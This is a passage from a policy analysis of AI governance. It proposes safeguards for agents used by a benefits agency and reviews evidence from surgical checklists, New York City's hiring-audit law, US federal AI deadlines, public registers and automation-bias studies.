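Old rules can fit new systems badly. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version. OCC (2026) said the regulators planned to request information about how banks use these systems. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agreed that the old approach did not suit language models but criticised the regulators for removing it without a replacement. It predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they test and monitor agents. The OCC's November framework gives examiners questions to ask, but banks still have no specific rule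 to follow.

Even an excellent NIST profile on agents would have the weaknesses of the framework it is based on. A supplier could still skip the guidance on stopping agents without giving a reason.

It is probably best to use profiles for advice that changes quickly, such as how to test for prompt injection, and binding rules for a few duties that should outlast today's agents. These duties are getting approval before irreversible actions, keeping complete logs and rehearsing how to stop the software. The rules should apply to any software that can change a person's money, records or legal position without a human decision, whatever technology it uses. Until a government writes them, the benefits agency can put them in its own policy and contracts.

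### Model wording for agents, suppliers and changes

The time limits and thresholds below are examples, and the agency should adjust them after its first drills and tests.

| Safeguard | Requirement | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent permissions | Each agent must have a named owner, its own account and a signed list of the data it may read and the actions it may take. The account must have no other permissions. | The signed list, compared with the account's actual permissions |
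| Approval | The payment system must reject an agent's change to a bank account or phone number unless a caseworker has approved it. No agent may be able to stop a payment. | A test in which the agent attempts each forbidden action, and a record of how long caseworkers take to approve changes |
| Logs | The agency must keep each agent's inputs, actions, approvals and model versions for three years, where the agent cannot alter them. | 20 random actions, traced from the letter to the result |
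| Stopping | The manager on duty must be able to disable any agent within five minutes. Staff must rehearse this every quarter, including the return to manual work. | Timed drill records, with the number of actions the agent took after the order to stop |
| Supplier updates | The supplier must give 30 days' notice before changing a model or its settings, and keep the old version running until the agency has tested the new one. It may make an urgent security fix at once if it tells the agency within 24 hours. | Notices, matched to the version numbers in the logs |
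| Supplier records | The supplier must provide logs and full test results within five working days of a request. It must secure the same rights from any company whose model it uses. | A trial request before signing, and the supplier's contract with the model's developer |
| Baseline | The agency must record flag rates, error rates and dismissal rates for the first month, overall and for claimants who used an interpreter. An independent reviewer must compare every later month with that record and investigate if the interpreter group's flag rate moves by more than four percentage points. Nobody may replace the original record. | The signed baseline, the monthly comparisons and the reviewer's findings |
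| Unapproved tools | Every six months, the head of information security must check network records, installed software and spending for AI tools, and survey staff anonymously. The agency may not discipline anyone for unapproved use that they report themselves. | The results, compared with the register, and a dated decision on every tool found |

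## How well the requirements work in practice

The benefits agency could adopt every requirement suggested so far and still harm as many claimants as before, if staff filled in the records without changing how they worked. Organisations rarely publish how many people their AI systems harm, so this is hard to check. Hospitals count deaths, so surgery is a better place to start.

### Surgical checklists

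The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms who the patient is and which operation they are having. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals in eight countries began using the checklist. *Surgical checklists* notes that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%.

Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months afterwards.

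| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,360 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Relative fall in deaths | 47% | 8.5%, not statistically significant |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ontario's figures are compatible with anything from no benefit to about a fifth fewer deaths, but not with a halving. If the 8.5% fall in deaths was real, the checklist saved about 64 lives in three months.

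Ontario also had less room to improve, since its patients were already about half as likely to die as those in the 2009 study. The largest gain in that study came from a hospital in the Philippines, where complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because far fewer wounds became infected. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, gives a smaller fall for the English hospital, from 12.4% to 8.0%. Without the Philippine hospital, the overall rate would still have fallen from about 10% to 7%, so that site alone does not explain the result.

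How hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. The eight hospitals had chosen to take part, trained their staff and knew that researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals were following a mandate and reported their own compliance. A nurse who ticked all 19 boxes alone after the operation would have raised the hospital's reported compliance without benefiting the patient.

*Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, fits this explanation. It recorded deaths at 17% of the facilities that used the checklist and 43% of those that did not. But well-run hospitals are likely to use the checklist and to be safer for other reasons.

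Most of this research has that problem. Neither the 2009 study nor the Ontario one had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes may have improved outcomes or hidden a benefit from the checklist. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* wrongly describes the 2009 study as randomised. A study of 45,591 patients at 426 European sites found no clear relationship between patterns of checklist use and death rates in individual countries.

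A checklist can also improve paperwork more than care. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* reports that after one hospital introduced a checklist for urinary catheters, the share of patients with a doctor's order for the catheter rose from 43% to 63%. Appropriate use of catheters also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. The review rates the study as at high risk of bias. Still, a benefits agency that counted only how often caseworkers ticked "file read" could mistake better paperwork for better casework.

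All of these studies compare a checklist with whatever staff did before. They can show that a checklist sometimes helps, but not that it works better than a general framework, because none of them makes that comparison.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

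For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95% of employers may not all have broken the law. Some use no such tool, and some may send notices only to people who apply. An employer can also decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. For example, the law covers a score that counts for more than any other factor, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell how many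 of the others were required to.

The published audits may also overrepresent tools with good results. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that figure. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This can be rational, because the city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day per violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant win a much larger sum in a discrimination case.

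*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later collected 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is below 0.8.

They also found, more worryingly, that in 83% of the audits some applicants had not given their race or sex, and auditors left those people out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their race. If all 40 were Black, the true ratio would be 0.64 if the tool rejected them all and 1.21 if it advanced them all.

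Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

New York City's own checks were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The state auditors also found that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department.

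The department relied on complaints for enforcement, which works poorly when applicants may not know about the law. It had also not used its own enforcement workbook, although the workbook set out a good procedure.

The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and a research division, and has made algorithmic decisions a priority. The law firm advises employers to list their automated hiring tools now.

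Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though enforcement was weak. Applicants benefited only if the people who replaced the software were less biased, and the law does not require employers to measure that.

### The April 2026 deadline in the United States

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their answers with their public inventories.

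| Agency | What it did or reported | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses, and withdrew or retired four others | The inventory cannot reveal uses that VA classified wrongly |
| Labor | Said it had met every requirement, and listed one high-impact use | None reported |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review |
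| State | Retired one high-impact use and kept two | Neither entry described an appeal process |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses | Neither had to meet the requirements any longer |

The deadline led agencies to withdraw or retire several tools. It also gave reporters a date and a list to check, so they could compare NASA's statement with its inventory. But five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security (DHS), had neither published an update nor answered FedScoop's questions.

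FedScoop found only one waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. This supports the suspicion that agencies would find it easier to declare a tool low-impact than to ask for a waiver.

DHS is the clearest case. Its inventory listed 238 uses of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. DHS accepted that 55 were high-impact but rejected OMB's presumption that another 49 were. One of the 49, ELITE, helps immigration officers decide which neighbourhoods to raid. DHS reasoned that ELITE's output was not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect individuals. Some of the 49 decisions may be correct, but this one is hard to accept because a wrong address could send armed officers to a family's home.

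Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and look for matching faces in a database. DHS accepted that the app was high-impact, but FedScoop reported in January 2026 that officers were already using it while ICE was still working on its impact assessment and monitoring plan. FedScoop (2026) also reported that DHS published an updated inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline.

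The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE failed to meet even minimal transparency standards. An agency can fill in every field of an inventory without disclosing much about how often a tool is wrong.

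An inventory can also omit tools. According to Lawfare, records released after a lawsuit show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) makes the VA's full set of answers less reassuring. Staff were using two general-purpose chat tools in patient care that the VA had not identified as high-impact. FedScoop reported that the VA's AI leaders compared generative AI to a search engine and put rapid access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical". The inspector general finished its analysis in February, two months before the deadline, so the findings describe the VA's preparations rather than its final position. But the case shows why somebody should check the tools an agency leaves off its high-impact list.

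### Public registers in other governments

The same difficulty affects public records elsewhere. UK central government departments have had to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by January. Canada launched a register in November 2025 that listed more than 400 AI systems. Subtracting the number of published impact assessments from 400 doesn't give the number missing, because many of those systems play no part in decisions about clients.

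New York City also relies on its own agencies to report the tools they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) quotes a city spokesman as saying that the latest report covers a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting better, using more AI, or both. An auditor would learn more by choosing 20 software contracts and checking whether the AI in them appears in the register.

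### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Nearly every checklist requires human oversight, which assumes that a person will notice when the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

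| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the machine's suggestion was right, but it made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced group answered wrongly more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The experiment was small, and doctors may behave differently with a real patient, but it is strong evidence against assuming that a qualified person will correct the machine's mistakes.

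A design that makes people think first can make them less likely to follow bad AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI about replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These people followed bad advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation. They also liked the system less, so an organisation that chose a design based on staff preference might pick the less safe one.

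Human review does not always improve on the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. A caseworker reviewing a benefits claim is probably more accurate than the AI if they can read the whole file and phone the claimant, but may not be if they have only two minutes per file.

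The agency can measure how often caseworkers catch wrong flags. Each month it could slip 40 old claims, which investigators have already confirmed as honest, into the roughly 540 flagged files that caseworkers read. If caseworkers dismissed 36 of the 40 flags, the estimated catch rate would be 90%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. After six months the agency would have 240 test files and a much narrower range.

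It could also add claims the tool had not flagged, so that they made up one file in five, without telling caseworkers which ones they were. Caseworkers could then no longer assume that every file was suspicious. This would add about 1,625 files a year and uncover only about seven of the 400 frauds the tool missed, so the reason to do it would be to keep caseworkers alert.

### Whether following NIST or ISO reduces harm

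None of the studies of surgery, hiring audits or human oversight measures whether organisations harm fewer people after they adopt the NIST framework or gain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Simply comparing certified and uncertified organisations would not show whether certification reduces harm. If certified agencies wrongly flagged 4% of honest claims and uncertified ones flagged 5%, the certificate might have helped, or more careful agencies might have been more likely to apply for it.

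A better study would take 40 agencies that all wanted certification and randomly choose 20 to be certified first. Researchers would use the same method to count wrong flags at all 40 before and after the first group's certification, and outsiders would check the counts. If the first 20 improved more than the others, certification would be the likely reason.

*Null Compliance* cites an experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013) on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories in that group cut their pollution.

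The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them, as Illinois will. It also shows that an audit can change what a company does, not only what it writes. The results apply less directly to AI, because chimney emissions are easier to measure than the unfairness of a decision, and Gujarat had a numerical limit that most AI rules lack.

### Signs of box-ticking

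An assessor who has only documents can still look for signs that nobody used them to make a decision. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask for more evidence.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers for different systems or users | Several New York employers published hiring audits with many of the same results | The law lets employers pool their data | The share of the data that came from this organisation |
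| An assessment finished after launch | ICE used Mobile Fortify before completing its impact assessment | Staff may have finished an earlier draft | Dated drafts and the first entry in the system's log |
| A new classification just before a deadline | The Energy Department exempted both of its deployed high-impact uses | The original classification may have been wrong | The written reason, its date and who approved it |
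| Missing basic facts | Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of audits | The employer may have published it elsewhere | The contract and installation records |
| Test data that could not reveal a problem | One hiring audit used randomly generated scores | A new tool may have no history | Results on real past cases |
| No failures | One New York auditor had published no audit with a "failed" result | Clients may not publish their failures | Every result, including unpublished ones |

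The last sign becomes stronger as the number of systems grows. If one tool in ten should fail, an honest reviewer would have a 59% chance of finding no failures among five tools, but only a 1.5% chance among 40. An assessor should therefore ask how many systems the organisation has refused, delayed or sent back for changes, and read the file for at least one of them.

### Flexible frameworks and fixed duties

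Supporters of flexible frameworks can cite Ontario, where mandating a checklist produced no clear benefit. Adapting a checklist locally may work better. A Brazilian heart hospital adapted the WHO checklist to its own operations, and *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links its use to 62% fewer deaths. The study was retrospective, so the checklist may not account for the whole reduction. But staff are more likely to take a checklist seriously if it covers the dangers they face.

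Fixed rules can also encourage people to work around them. New York's definition of a hiring tool gives employers a reason to change how much weight they place on a score, and OMB's gives agencies a reason to argue about what counts as a "principal basis". A team that spends time on those arguments has less time to test the tool.

The argument for fixed duties is that discretion failed in most of these cases. Employers in New York decided for themselves whether the law applied, and DHS did much the same with its 49 exempted uses. The VA's leaders judged some safeguards impractical. A more flexible rule would have given all of them more room to make the same choices and made those choices harder for outsiders to notice.

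The US Defense Department's experience also suggests that flexible programmes need some firm rules. The department treats Responsible AI as a changing approach rather than a fixed list. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found problems with staffing and with coordination between parts of the department. It recommended that the department define roles, responsibilities and how often its coordinating group should meet.

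This evidence supports fixed duties most strongly for deciding which systems the rules cover, who checks them and what happens if they fail. Flexibility makes more sense for the tests themselves, because a heart surgeon and a benefits caseworker need different questions. Neither should be able to decide alone that the questions don't apply.
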